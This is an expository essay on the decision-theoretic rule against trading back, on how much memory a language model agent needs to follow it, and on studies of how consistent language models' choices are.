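# Never-trade-back rules in language model agents with little or no memory

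## The rule against trading back and the record it depends on

An agent (a person, firm or machine) follows a never-trade-back rule if it never chooses an option it considers strictly worse than one it has already turned down or given up. The rule comes from decision theory, the study of how agents should choose given what they want and believe. It protects agents that cannot rank all of their options. Without the rule, such an agent can make a series of trades, each acceptable at the time, and end up with something worse than it started with. Philosophers call this a dynamic choice problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) defines as a series of choices that serves one's concerns badly even though each choice seems well suited to them.

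Following the rule requires a record of what has been given up. People mostly keep that record in their heads. A language model works only from the text in its current input, so it can follow the rule only if that text includes the record.

### Preferential gaps

Most of decision theory assumes that preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options X and Y, the agent finds X at least as good as Y, Y at least as good as X, or both. An agent is indifferent if both hold and has a preferential gap if neither does. An observer cannot tell indifference from a gap by watching a single choice, since in either case the agent may take either option. Slightly improving one option can reveal the difference. An agent that is indifferent between two piles of ten dollars will choose whichever pile gains an eleventh, but an agent with a gap may still have no preference after one option improves.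 In *Pick the sugar*, Bradley describes a traveller who cannot rank a scuba holiday against a safari. The traveller prefers the safari with an extra $50 of spending money to the safari without it, but still cannot rank the improved safari against the scuba holiday.

Bradley lists several possible sources of such gaps: the two options may be good in different ways, the agent may have poor access to its own preferences, or the options may be bets on events whose probability the agent cannot determine.

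The standard worry about gaps is the money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with something worse than it could have kept. The simplest version has two steps, and Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, credits it to the philosopher Ruth Chang and calls it the Single-Souring Money Pump. A souring of A, written A−, is exactly like A except that it is certainly inferior in some respect the agent cares about. The agent starts with A and can trade it for B. If it does, it can then trade B for A−. The agent has a gap between A and B and another between B and A−, so its preferences don't rule out either trade. If it makes both, it ends up with A− when it could have kept A, even though it knew about both offers from the beginning.

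### The purchasing agent

Suppose software that buys parts for a factory holds supply contract A. Contract B has the same list price. A delivers faster, but B's parts last longer, and the software cannot rank the two unless their total costs differ by at least $50, in which case it prefers the cheaper one. Each swap costs $10 in fees, and for any given contract the software prefers to have paid less.

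Swapping A for B leaves the agent with B at $10, which it cannot rank against A at $0. Swapping back leaves it with A at $20, which it cannot rank against B at $10. But A at $20 is worse than A at $0. The suppliers can continue this indefinitely because the two options in each swap always differ by $10, never by $50.

This is a non-forcing pump, meaning that the agent's preferences permit each losing step but don't compel it, as they would in a forcing pump. Gustafsson doubts that non-forcing pumps can be used to exploit an agent, since the agent might stop at B, and then the exploiter has merely traded B for A. That doubt is less reassuring when the offers are repeated. If the software settles every unranked offer by tossing a fair coin and the suppliers make twenty offers, it accepts ten on average and pays $100. The chance that it accepts fewer than two is about one in 50,000.

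The never-trade-back rule stops the swapping early. The table compares an agent without the rule that happens to accept every offer with one that accepts every offer the rule allows.

| Offer, at $10 a swap | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| B for A | Accepts, holds B at $10 | Accepts, holds B at $10, records that it gave up A at $0 |
| A for B | Accepts, holds A at $20 | Refuses, because A at $20 is worse than A at $0 |
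| B for A | Accepts, holds B at $30 | Already holds B |
| A for B | Accepts, holds A at $40 | Refuses again |

The agent on the right finishes with B at $10, which by its own preferences is no worse than what it started with. It can still trade. If A's supplier cut the price by $30, the rule would allow the agent to take A back, leaving it $10 better off than with A at $0. The agent could also take a third contract, C, at $20 if C had the same list price and the same kind of gap against A and B. Once the fees reach $50, every contract at that list price is worse than A at $0, so the agent stops swapping.

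A rule that forbids only getting back the identical item would not work, because A at $20 is not the same as A at $0. In every pump of this type, the agent gets back a slightly worse version of what it gave up, so a ban on exact matches would not stop it. Matching by the contract's name also fails, because the supplier can reissue A under a new number, with payment due in 29 days instead of 30. The ban does not cover the new contract, and the pump runs as before. A ban by name would also block a discounted A, which is a real improvement. The agent needs a trade record, which is a stored list of the options it has turned down or given up, or a summary sufficient to apply the rule. The entries have to describe those options well enough for the agent to compare new offers with them.

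### Thornley's argument

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed the rule to counter a common argument in AI safety that advanced artificial agents will have complete preferences because agents with gaps in their preferences can be exploited. Petersen (2023) explains in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that Thornley's proposal for AI systems that willingly shut down at the press of a button relies on such gaps.

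Thornley's policy is that "if I previously turned down some option X", then "I will not choose any option that I strictly disprefer to X". Trading A away counts as turning down the option of keeping it. The first of Thornley's two claims for the policy is that it makes the agent immune to every money pump for completeness. This follows almost immediately, because such a pump has to end with the agent choosing an option it strictly disprefers to one it turned down, and the policy forbids that choice.

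The other claim is that the policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences. Thornley's argument for it assumes that strict preference is transitive (if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z), that the agent knows in advance what offers it will get, and that it can use backward induction, which means predicting its later choices and taking them into account now. Suppose the agent can either stop with A or go on to a choice between B and C. If it goes on, at least one of B and C must be no worse than A, because otherwise it would have foreseen the loss and stopped. Now suppose the policy rules out B because B is worse than A, which leaves C. Choosing C would go against the agent's preferences only if it preferred B to C. But then C would be worse than B and so, by transitivity, worse than A. Both options would be worse than A, and the agent would have stopped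 with A instead of going on.

In this proof, transitivity alone ensures that no permitted option is worse than a forbidden one, because anything worse than a forbidden option is also worse than whatever made that option forbidden, and so is forbidden too. The assumptions that the agent knows the offers in advance and reasons backward ensure only that it has a permitted option left to choose.

### When every offer is forbidden

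In an open market, offers arrive unannounced, so an agent cannot count on having a permitted option. This usually does no harm, because the agent can refuse and keep what it holds, which stays permitted as long as the agent has not turned down something strictly better.

The rule causes trouble when the agent loses what it holds. Suppose B's supplier goes bankrupt after the swap. A's supplier will reinstate A for $60, and a successor firm will continue B for $60. Either would bring total fees to $70. Having no contract would stop the factory, which is worse than either. The software prefers A at $0 to all three options, so the rule, taken literally, forbids all of them.

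The software should then choose by its present preferences, discarding any option that is worse than another still available and picking from the rest. Here that rules out only having no contract. Entries from before the bankruptcy should no longer constrain its choices, since nothing on the market can match them, but any option it turns down from now on should. If it dropped the rule entirely, the suppliers could restart the money pump at $70. The loss does not count against having gaps in its preferences. Petersen observes that complete preferences would not have helped agents that discover new options too late to take the best path. A full ranking would likewise not have helped a buyer who had swapped to B before the bankruptcy.

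### Petersen's version of the rule

Petersen's choice rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, brings in the past in a slightly different way. It applies to plans, meaning specifications of what to choose at each later point. A plan is permissible if it meets two conditions:

- It is acceptable now. The agent strictly prefers no other available plan to it, and is not indifferent between it and a plan that it has already eliminated.
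- No other plan that is acceptable now was more choiceworthy at an earlier point.

Only the condition about earlier choiceworthiness depends on the past. In the two-step pump, B and A− are both acceptable once the agent holds B. Earlier, when A was still available, B was acceptable but A− was not, because the agent prefers A to A−. The condition therefore rules out A−, and the agent keeps B. Because the condition only breaks ties among plans that are acceptable under the agent's present preferences, it cannot make the agent choose against them. It also cannot leave the agent with nothing to choose, whereas Thornley's wording can.

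Petersen proves that an agent planning by this rule, in a decision tree it knows, reaches only outcomes that were acceptable at the start. The result extends to trees with chance events, provided that the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do after it. With backward induction even that proviso is unnecessary. (Critics dispute whether an agent following such a rule ends up behaving as though it had a completion, a full ranking that fills its gaps.)

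Petersen also shows that the preferences of an agent with neither foresight nor memory never compel it to accept a sure loss, as long as they contain no cycle with a strict preference in it. Those preferences can still permit such losses, and the record protects the agent from them.

### Cycles are different

Thornley's proof depends on transitivity, so it fails for preferences that run in a circle. Suppose a buyer prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It starts with A, trades it for C, and is then offered B for C. The never-trade-back rule forbids this trade because the buyer has already given up A, which it prefers to B. To obey the rule, the buyer has to refuse B even though it prefers B to C.

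Gustafsson draws the same distinction when discussing resolute choice, the approach of sticking to a plan one has adopted. Under what Gustafsson calls the Conservative Approach, an agent follows its plan as long as it does not prefer to depart from it. This blocks the money pumps that exploit gaps, but not those that exploit strict cycles, because an agent with cyclic preferences will at some point prefer to depart. That agent would need the Counter-Preferential Approach, which means following the plan even against its preference at that moment. Gustafsson considers this irrational, though that judgment can be disputed. A record of past trades would let either kind of agent follow the rule against trading back, but an agent with cycles would repeatedly have to turn down things it prefers, while an agent with gaps would give up nothing it prefers.

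### Whether the past should count

Gustafsson has a more basic objection to the rule, which also applies to gaps. It rests on decision-tree separability, the principle that whether an option is rational depends only on the parts of the decision tree that the agent can still reach. When an agent that has traded A for B is offered A−, it can no longer get A. Its earlier chance to keep A is therefore irrelevant, and it now has to choose between B and A−, which it cannot rank. Gustafsson thinks the mistake is the earlier trade. If the agent ends up with A−, the choice it should regret is giving up A, so an agent that foresees the offer of A− should keep A.

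An agent that takes such precautions falls into another trap, which Gustafsson calls the Precaution Money Pump. The agent starts with A and is offered first A−, then a still worse version A−−, then B. Accepting any offer ends the dealings. If it refuses all three, it chooses between A and B−, a slightly worse B. Gustafsson reasons backward from the end. The agent cannot rank A and B−, so it might take B−. To avoid that risk, it would accept B when offered. One step earlier, the choice is therefore between A−− and B, which it also cannot rank, so it might take A−−. To avoid that risk, it accepts A− at the start. It ends up with A− although it could have kept A by refusing every offer and then choosing A, but it never had a safe way to wait.

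A never-trade-back agent knows beforehand that it will not take A−− after refusing A−, or B− after refusing B. It therefore has no reason to pay at the start, and it can wait and end up with A or B. Gustafsson maintains that the agent should take precautions even if it is certain what it will choose later. This seems to be the weakest step in the argument, since an agent certain that it will never take A−− has nothing to guard against. But avoiding the payment does depend on that certainty. An agent that expects its later self to have lost the record of what it refused faces the risk again, and so has a reason to pay in advance.

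Separability concerns which facts bear on the rationality of a choice, so it can apply to agents that remember what they gave up, as real agents do. An agent may know that it once had A and still regard this as irrelevant. Gustafsson's book describes the later stages of an agent as acting with full knowledge of what the earlier stages chose.

A better reply is compatible with separability. On Gustafsson's account, neither B nor A− is an irrational choice once A is gone, so an agent that always takes B at that point violates no requirement of rationality. Gustafsson grants that the Conservative Approach conflicts with separability only if one adds that departing from the plan would be irrational. The designer of a purchasing agent does not need to add that. The designer wants the software to stop paying fees for nothing, and it is enough that the software reliably refuses A at $20.

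Bradley gives a positive reason for the habit. When the agent must take something and its present preferences don't settle what, it may as well let its earlier choices break the tie, because it does better by following that general policy. The philosopher Adam Elga objects that planning views of this kind place different requirements on the same choice depending on how the agent arrived at it. Bradley answers by distinguishing choosing from picking. Present preferences alone govern choosing, as separability requires, and earlier commitments matter only when the agent picks among options that its preferences leave open. Each choice creates these commitments automatically, without an explicit plan, so they also cover trades that nobody anticipated, which is an advantage over planning for an agent in an open market.

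People can look biased when they base a choice on the past. *Choices without preferences* (2025), an article in *Psychological Review*, argues that incomplete preferences help explain several well-known anomalies of human choice, including the tendency to stay with the status quo and the sunk cost effect.

### The parts of a language model agent

A language model may be fully disposed to honour its earlier trades but have no access to them. The complaint about memory wrongly ascribes this position to Gustafsson's agents. How a model comes to lack access depends on how engineers build agents out of models.

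A model call is a single run of the model, in which software sends it a text and gets a text back. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, normally stay the same from one call to the next. The model is also stateless, which means that the only information it has from earlier calls is whatever someone puts into the next input. A chat feels continuous because the software resends the earlier messages with each new one. The context window is the largest amount of text the model can take in at one call, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When the history is longer than the window, the software has to leave some of it out.

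The harness is the ordinary software around the model. It builds the input for each call, stores data, and carries out tool calls, which are the model's written requests for actions such as signing a contract. An instance is one running copy of a model with its own context. A company can run many instances of the same model for the same purpose. They have identical weights, but none of them receives what another has read unless the harness passes it on. An outside store is a file or database that the harness can read and write, and that remains after a call ends.

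In the purchasing example, the harness could write "gave up A at $0" to such a store after the swap to B and copy that line into the input of every later call. If it does not, and the messages about the swap are no longer in the context, the next call's input shows that the factory holds B and that A is available for a $10 fee. The model cannot rank these two options, and nothing in its input rules out swapping back to A.

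## How much an agent must remember to keep the rule

A purchasing agent may turn down thousands of offers a year, but the harness doesn't need a line such as "gave up A at $0" for each one. If strict preference is transitive, most entries are redundant, and the trade record stays short for most realistic sets of options. Even where no entry is redundant, an exact record of a thousand options fits in about four kilobytes.

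### Which entries the agent can drop

If the record contains two options, D and E, and the agent prefers D to E, then anything worse than E is also worse than D. The entry for D already forbids everything the entry for E forbids, so the harness can delete the entry for E. Repeating this leaves only the options that are not worse than any other declined option. The agent has no strict preference between any two of these, and where it is indifferent between two, one entry can stand for both. The record therefore never needs more entries than the largest set of mutually unranked options.

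Many refused offers don't need an entry in the record. An offer that the rule forbids is by definition worse than something already recorded. An offer worse than what the agent holds can also go unrecorded, because the agent's own preference rules it out while the agent holds the better option. Once the agent gives that option up, the new entry for it also covers the refused offer.

In the purchasing example, the software always prefers a cheaper version of the same contract, so it needs one number for each kind of contract, the lowest total fees at which it gave up or turned down that kind. The rule forbids a new offer if it would cost more than the number for its own kind, or at least $50 more than the number for any other kind.

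The software also needs a running total of what it has paid. Suppose it has swapped A for B and then B for C, paying $20 in all, and B's supplier offers B back for a $10 fee. The record shows that the software had paid $10 in total when it last held B. Without the running total, it would treat the offer as B at $10 again, which is no worse. Adding the fee to the running total shows that it would hold B after paying $30, so it refuses.

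When the agent declines an option, the harness compares it with the entries already in the record. If one of them is better, the harness discards the new option. Otherwise it adds the new option and deletes every entry that the new one beats. *Simple, efficient maxima-finding algorithms for multidimensional samples* (Chen, Hwang and Tsai, 2009) describes this as the most widely used way to find the unbeaten items in a list. It also gives the typical number of unbeaten items when each item has scores on d attributes and beats another only if it is at least as good on all of them and better on at least one. Out of n items, the number unbeaten grows roughly as (log n)^(d−1) if the attributes vary independently, and as n^(1−1/d) if items that do well on one attribute tend to do badly on another. For two attributes and 10,000 declined offers, that is about ten entries if the attributes are independent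 and a hundred if they conflict. Markets are probably closer to the conflicting case, since sellers charge more for better goods.

The memory an agent needs also has an upper limit that doesn't depend on how long it has been trading. Let w be the size of the largest set of mutually unranked options. Robert Dilworth proved in 1950 that the options can then be sorted into w ladders, where the agent can rank any two options on the same ladder. In the purchasing example, each kind of contract is a ladder, with its possible prices as the rungs. A record without redundant entries contains at most one option from each ladder. If there are |U| possible options in total, there are at most (|U|/w + 1)^w such records, so w log2(|U|/w + 1) bits are enough to tell them apart. For about a trillion possible options (2^40) on 1,000 ladders, that comes to about 30,000 bits.

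Deleting redundant entries is safe only while the agent's preferences stay the same. If the factory later decides that durability matters more than speed, the agent may need a deleted entry to apply the rule. The harness must also clear the old entries after a loss such as the bankruptcy of B's supplier, because otherwise A at $0 would make every later entry look redundant.

### Options with no order to exploit

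Some agents have preferences that make almost none of their trading history redundant. An example is a dealer in one-off collectibles, each with a 40-bit catalogue number, who cannot rank any item against any other at the fees involved. Every swap costs $10, with no discounts, so an item that comes back always has a higher total cost than before. For this dealer, the rule reduces to a test of set membership, which checks whether the item is among those the dealer has already given up or turned down.

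Computer scientists use a game between two players to study how long such a record has to be. Alice and Bob each have an input that the other can't see. Alice sends Bob a single message, and Bob must answer a question that depends on both inputs. The question's one-way communication complexity is the shortest message length that is enough for every pair of inputs. In *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)*, Roughgarden (2015) uses this measure to find out how much memory a program needs if it reads its data only once. Alice runs the program on the first part of the data and sends Bob the contents of its memory, and Bob continues the run on the rest. Alice's message is only as long as the program's memory, so the program needs at least as much memory as the shortest message that works.

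Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, applied the same idea to compaction, which replaces a long conversation history with a shorter selection or summary that fits the context window. They proved that the shortest summary sufficient to answer a given set of later questions, at a given error rate, is exactly as long as the shortest message in the corresponding game. This is because any compaction method has one procedure that writes the summary before the question is known and another that answers the question from the summary. If Alice runs the first and Bob runs the second, they are playing the game. Likewise, any strategy for the game is a compaction method.

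The result is about information, not computation. A lower bound on the length applies to every summariser, because no model, however capable, can recover what the summary leaves out. An upper bound shows only that some method achieves that length, and a language model writing prose may be unable to carry out that method.

A summary can be too short to distinguish every possible history. If there are more possible histories than possible summaries, two different histories must produce the same summary. *KVMem* (Chai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about compaction in agents. Suppose the dealer gave up a vase in one of these histories and never saw it in the other. When someone offers the vase, the dealer's software has the same input in both cases. If it refuses, it passes up a permitted trade in the history where the dealer never saw the vase, and if it accepts, it trades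 back in the history where the dealer gave it up.

An exact record therefore needs enough bits to distinguish every possible set of declined items. For N items out of |U| possible ones, that takes at least N log2(|U|/N) bits. With 1,000 items out of 2^40, this bound is 1,000 × (40 − 9.97), or about 30,000 bits, and the exact minimum is about 31,500. Listing the catalogue numbers would take 40,000 bits, or five kilobytes, so a cleverer encoding would save little.

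The form of the summary can matter more when there are few possible items. Tirmazi and colleagues compare methods that can only select items to keep with methods that can write anything. Suppose there are 1,024 possible items and the later question asks for all the recorded ones. A method that writes freely can use a checklist with one bit per item, or 1,024 bits. A method that keeps the items themselves needs room for all of them at ten bits each, or 10,240 bits, to guarantee a correct answer.

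None of these sizes is large for a current model. In an experiment by the same researchers, 15,000 web addresses took up about 500,000 tokens, so a thousand entries of that length would take about 33,000. That is about 3% of the million-token context window they report for Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's models. An agent that makes millions of unrelated trades could still run out of room, but most agents have enough to keep the rule.

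### False alarms and misses

A record can be shorter still if some errors are acceptable. The standard example is the Bloom filter, which Burton Bloom introduced in 1970. For 1,000 items and a 1% error rate, it is a row of about 9,600 bits, all initially zero. Seven fixed functions convert each item's catalogue number into seven positions in the row. To record an item, the harness sets the bits at those positions to one. To check one, it reads the same bits. If any bit is zero, the harness never recorded the item. If all seven are one, the harness probably did record it, but other items may have set those bits by coincidence.

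A Bloom filter needs about 1.44 N log2(1/ε) bits, where ε is the chance of a false positive. The number of possible items doesn't appear in this formula, which is why the filter can be smaller than any exact record.

| Record of 1,000 items out of 2^40 | Size in bits | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| List of catalogue numbers | 40,000 | None |
| Shortest exact record | About 31,500 | None |
| Bloom filter | About 9,600 | 1% false alarms, no misses |
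| Theoretical minimum without misses | About 6,600 | 1% false alarms, no misses |

A false alarm makes the agent refuse a trade that the rule permits, so it keeps what it has and loses only the gain from that trade. A miss makes the agent overlook an item it gave up, which lets suppliers use a money pump to extract fees from it. False alarms are therefore usually the better error for a trading agent. A Bloom filter produces only false alarms, because the bits for a recorded item never return to zero.

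Allowing some misses would save little space. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, worked out the exact trade-off between the two errors for cases where possible items vastly outnumber recorded ones. By their formula, a record with 1% false alarms and no misses needs at least 6.6 bits per item. If the dealer accepts missing one recorded item in ten, the minimum drops only to 5.5 bits. They also studied a "reverse Bloom filter", which would make misses but never false alarms. They show that the space it needs per item grows without limit as the number of possible items grows, unless it forgets everything.

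The 1% figure holds only up to the number of items the filter was built for, a condition stated in the lecture notes *Algorithms for Massive Data* (2023). If the dealer's software recorded 2,000 items in a filter built for 1,000, the false alarm rate would rise from 1% to about 16%. A supplier could cause this deliberately by making a thousand offers that the software is sure to refuse.

Suppliers can also search for false alarms. Naor and Yogev (2014), in *Bloom Filters in Adversarial Environments*, studied opponents who choose each query after seeing the answers to earlier ones, such as a spammer who tests which addresses pass a mail filter. Such an opponent may find many items that the filter wrongly treats as recorded, but can't find a recorded item that the filter misses. Probing can therefore make the dealer refuse good trades, but it can't make a pump possible. Their remedy is to scramble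 each item with a secret key before it reaches the filter, which adds only the length of the key to the memory required.

That remedy assumes that the opponent cannot read the filter itself. The theorem of Tirmazi and colleagues has a similar limit. It covers questions from a known distribution and questions from an adversary who hasn't seen the summary, but not questions from an adversary who sees the summary before choosing them. The lower bounds still apply in that case, since such an adversary can do everything a blind one can. But a summary that errs on 1% of questions chosen blindly may err on every question from a supplier who has read it and knows what is missing. An exact record has no errors to exploit and takes only four kilobytes, so an agent that expects hostile suppliers has little reason to accept an approximate one.

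### Why the rule asks more than membership

The dealer could match items by catalogue number only because costs never fell and no two items were comparable. Most agents need more than exact matching, but a Bloom filter can only match exactly. A filter that contains A at $0 will normally return no match for A at $20.

The harness could instead check the filter for every possible option that is better than the offer, but false alarms would add up. If there are 100 such options, none of them recorded, and each check has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 63%, so the agent would refuse most of the trades it ought to consider.

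Making each check more reliable takes more memory. In *Approximate Range Emptiness in Constant Time and Optimal Space*, Goswami, Grønlund and colleagues (2014) studied records of points on a number line, used to check whether any recorded point lies within a given range. Checking each of the L values in a range separately, with an error rate of ε for the whole range, takes about log2(L/ε) bits per recorded point. They proved that no method can do much better when ε is small. For 1,000 values and a 1% error rate, this is 16.6 bits per point, compared with 6.6 for a single value.

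If the set of better options can be any set, approximation no longer helps. Tirmazi and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that has recorded which outside software packages a project uses and must later say whether any of them appears on a list of packages with known security flaws. The list could be very long and include any package. They show that the agent then needs about as much space as storing the package names would take, even if it is allowed to err at a constant rate.

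Preferences over trades are rarely so disorderly. Transitivity means that many options may be better than a given offer, but it also makes most declined options redundant. A buyer who wants to know whether it has ever declined contract A at a lower price only needs to check the lowest price on record. Such a buyer can answer the full question exactly by keeping a short list of the declined options that no other declined option beats. A Bloom filter of all declined options takes more space and answers only part of the question.

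### A test of a deployed summariser

Tirmazi and colleagues also compared a working compaction system with these bounds. They tested Anthropic's compaction endpoint, an online service that summarises a conversation when it passes a set length, with the company's model Claude Opus 4.8. They filled the context with 15,000 web addresses from a public dataset of malicious URLs. In the compaction prompt, they told the model that the original messages would disappear, that all later questions would be about whether a given address was in the set, and that it could use whatever representation would minimise errors.

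The researchers then asked 200 questions, each in a separate request that contained only the summary. Half were about addresses in the set, and half were about addresses from the same dataset that they had left out. They ran the test three times with different samples and got error rates of 50.5%, 53.5% and 55.5%, so the summaries were no more useful than guessing. As a control, they asked the same questions with all 15,000 addresses still in the context. The error rate fell to 2%, which shows that the loss came from compaction.

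The summaries were about 14,000 bits long, or slightly less than one bit per address. At that length, a Bloom filter would have gotten about a third of the questions wrong, and even the best method theoretically possible would have gotten about a quarter wrong. The model's choice to write so little therefore partly explains the failure. A Bloom filter with 1% false alarms would have needed about 144,000 bits, ten times the length of the summaries but only a fiftieth of the original text. The model instead described the set in general terms, mentioning imitation PayPal pages, botnet files and Canadian hockey, and planned to judge each address by whether it seemed to fit.

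The model mostly made the type of error that is worse for a trading agent. It failed to recognise 97%, 79% and 63% of the recorded addresses in the three runs, while its false alarm rates were 4%, 28% and 48%. If the addresses had been options the agent had declined, a money pump could have used most of them.

Tirmazi and colleagues caution that they tested only one endpoint with one model on one dataset, and that other prompts or later versions may do better. A long list of arbitrary strings is also about the hardest thing to summarise in prose. A purchasing agent's record might be a single line with three prices, and the test doesn't show whether a summariser would keep that line. However, summaries can also lose short standing instructions. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) investigates this problem.

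In the control run, the model failed to recognise 4% of the addresses in the set even though every address was in view. Such errors are possible with short records too. Hergert, Berend and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Brittleness of LLMs* that models' answers to membership questions can change with the wording of the prompt, the order of the items and how closely the items are related in meaning, even when the set is very small and listed in full in the prompt. A few lines of ordinary code in the harness could do this lookup without error.

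## How consistent language models' choices are across separate prompts

A model with no trade record in its input answers each offer without taking its other answers into account, although the same weights produce them all. Researchers who study models' preferences mostly collect choices the same way, with one question per prompt and nothing carried over, so their results show roughly how a model would respond to a trader who makes each offer in a separate call.

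The results are also relevant to whether a record of past choices would help. An agent with preferential gaps can follow the never-trade-back rule without turning down any option it prefers, but an agent with cyclic preferences sometimes has to turn one down to follow the rule.

### Transitivity when answers vary

A model can answer the same question differently when asked again, because software usually picks each token at random according to the probabilities the model assigns. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is, and at temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token. When picks are random, a single cycle across three pairwise choices is weak evidence that the model's preferences are cyclic, because an agent that made each choice by tossing a fair coin would produce a cycle a quarter of the time.

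Psychologists have therefore restated transitivity in terms of probabilities. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, tested two such versions:

- Under weak stochastic transitivity, an agent that chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, also chooses A over C at least half the time.
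- Under the mixture model, the agent draws a complete ranking at random for each choice and follows it. For sets of up to five options, this holds exactly when P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) is at most 1 for every three options.

An agent can satisfy either condition while violating the other.

The researchers gave ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models choices between simple gambles, many of them from Amos Tversky's 1969 experiments on intransitive choice in people. In one set, the gambles run from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00, and each gamble offers a slightly smaller prize than the last but a slightly better chance of winning it. They collected 60,000 choices, each a single token, using five sets of gambles, six wordings, both orders of presentation and ten random seeds. They compared each version of transitivity with an unrestricted model that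 allows cycles. Of 600 comparisons, 11 gave substantial evidence against transitivity, ten of them against the mixture model and one against weak stochastic transitivity. All 11 involved models fine-tuned for chat or for following instructions, and seven involved Llama 3 8B Instruct. Wording also mattered, since six of the 11 occurred when the prompt gave probabilities as percentages and prizes with a dollar sign.

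This is good evidence against strong cycles but weaker evidence for stable rankings. Each pair's score combines both orders in which the gambles were presented, so a model that always took whichever gamble came first would score 50% on every pair, which violates neither condition.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios described by expected return and standard deviation, again with a single token and no reasoning. They presented each pair in both orders and subtracted the advantage a portfolio got from its position. When two choices among three portfolios implied a ranking, the third choice agreed with it at least 95.7% of the time in eleven of the models and 85.7% of the time in Claude 4.5 Haiku. Whenever one portfolio had both a higher return and lower risk, every model favoured it.

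Order had a large effect. When the two portfolios were identical, an unbiased model would give each label half the probability, which scores 1 on Buchanan and Foster's index. Nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1, so they put nearly all the probability on one label. Buchanan and Foster consider this harmless, since the buyer gets the same portfolio either way. It matters more for a trading agent, because position could also decide its choice between different options it cannot rank. The purchasing software that tossed a coin over twenty unranked offers lost $100 on average. If it always took the option listed first, and the harness always listed the supplier's offer first, it would lose $200.

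Buchanan and Foster also added a third portfolio that was worse than the other two. A consistent chooser would keep the same odds of choosing one original portfolio over the other, but these odds shifted in every model, severely in some.

### Making one option slightly better

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) is a major source of the claim that language models have coherent preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues made models choose between pairs of outcomes and fitted a utility to each outcome, with a mean and a variance to allow for noise. They found that larger models had more transitive and more complete preferences. However, a forced choice doesn't let a model answer that it neither prefers one outcome nor is indifferent between them, so decisive answers do not establish completeness in the philosophers' sense.

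*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), a later test of 20 models, partly supports the trend. On a dataset from the question-and-answer website Quora, the probability of a cycle in a model's choices fell as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.67. However, some of the weaker models had strong position biases. Excluding those models, the correlation was −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. On GDPval, a set of professional tasks, the correlation without the biased models was only −0.25, which could easily be chance.

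In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) test the claim further by changing the options. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer A+ to B, where A+ has more of what makes A good. If it instead prefers B to A+, its preferences form a cycle: A+ over A, A over B, and B over A+.

The researchers took outcomes from the study by Mazeika and colleagues and built a ladder of seven versions around each: the original, three worse and three better. One ladder runs from a person feeling a faint flicker of contentment for ten minutes to the same person feeling happier than ever before. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the versions. After people reviewed them and GPT-5.5 checked that they were in the right order, 100 ladders remained. The researchers then asked the model to choose between each version and each of 30 fixed alternatives, repeating every question ten times in each order at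 temperature zero. The share of trials in which the model picks a version should never fall as the version improves.

Across 16 model configurations, an average of 59.5% of these seven-point curves never fell. The share ranged from 10.1% for a base model, which has had no training beyond predicting text, to 80.1% for Opus 4.6 with reasoning. Yet when choosing directly between two rungs of the same ladder, the models picked the better one 97.3% of the time on average. In an example from MINT Lab's *Incoherent Values?*, an online presentation of the study, GLM-4.5 Hybrid chose between a rung of the happiness ladder and saving an alligator from death. The model became less likely to choose the person's happiness at two of the steps up the ladder, including the step to the top rung.

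Larger models did not reliably score higher. Among OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models without reasoning, the smallest (Nano) scored 25.3%, the middle one (Mini) 54.1% and the largest 41.3%. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, scored 60%.

At most 40.5% of curves contain preference cycles, because every cycle makes a curve fall and 59.5% of curves passed. The actual figure could be lower, since a curve fails even if the share only falls from 50% to 48%, while a cycle requires the model to choose A over B most of the time and B over A+ most of the time. The failure rate for a single improvement is also lower than the rate for a whole curve. If each of the six steps up a ladder were equally likely to fail, independently of the others, a pass rate of 59.5% would correspond to a failure rate of about 8% per step.

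A curve also passes if the model picks the fixed alternative every time, however good the rung. Ajayi and colleagues note that the curves for Opus 4.6 were unusually flat, so its high score may partly reflect lopsided comparisons that it was unlikely to fail. The base model's score is hard to compare with the others because the researchers calculated its choices from exact token probabilities, and even a tiny dip in these counts as a failure.

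### Budgets and prices

Economists can test consistency with budgets instead of pairwise choices. They give the agent a budget and a list of prices, observe what it buys, and repeat this with other prices. Each purchase reveals a preference for the chosen basket over any other the agent could have afforded. Under the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP), if a chain of these preferences leads from basket A to basket B, then A must not have been cheaper than B when the agent bought B. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that purchases satisfy GARP exactly when some well-behaved utility function could have produced them (Andrews, 2026, *Revealed Rationality*).

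Suppose bolts cost $2 and nuts $1 on Monday, and the prices swap on Tuesday. A buyer with $9 a day buys four bolts and a nut on Monday, then a bolt and four nuts on Tuesday. On each day, the other day's basket would have cost only $6. If prices keep alternating, a middleman can buy each basket when it costs $6 and sell it to this buyer for $9 the next day. The profit is $6 on $18 of spending, which gives a money-pump index of one third. Another measure, the Critical Cost Efficiency Index, is the largest fraction of the budget that can be treated as available without the buyer's choices contradicting each other. It is two thirds for this buyer and 1 for a consistent buyer.

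Andrews points out that the efficiency index can equal 1 even when purchases violate GARP. Money-pump indices are positive exactly when there is a violation, but a tiny change in the purchases can make them jump. Neither measure distinguishes circular preferences from an inability to rank some options. If the buyer cannot rank the two baskets, even with $3 of extra parts added to one, it may reasonably take either basket on either day. The index then measures how much a trader could extract from a buyer with no record of its past choices, not whether the buyer's preferences are circular.

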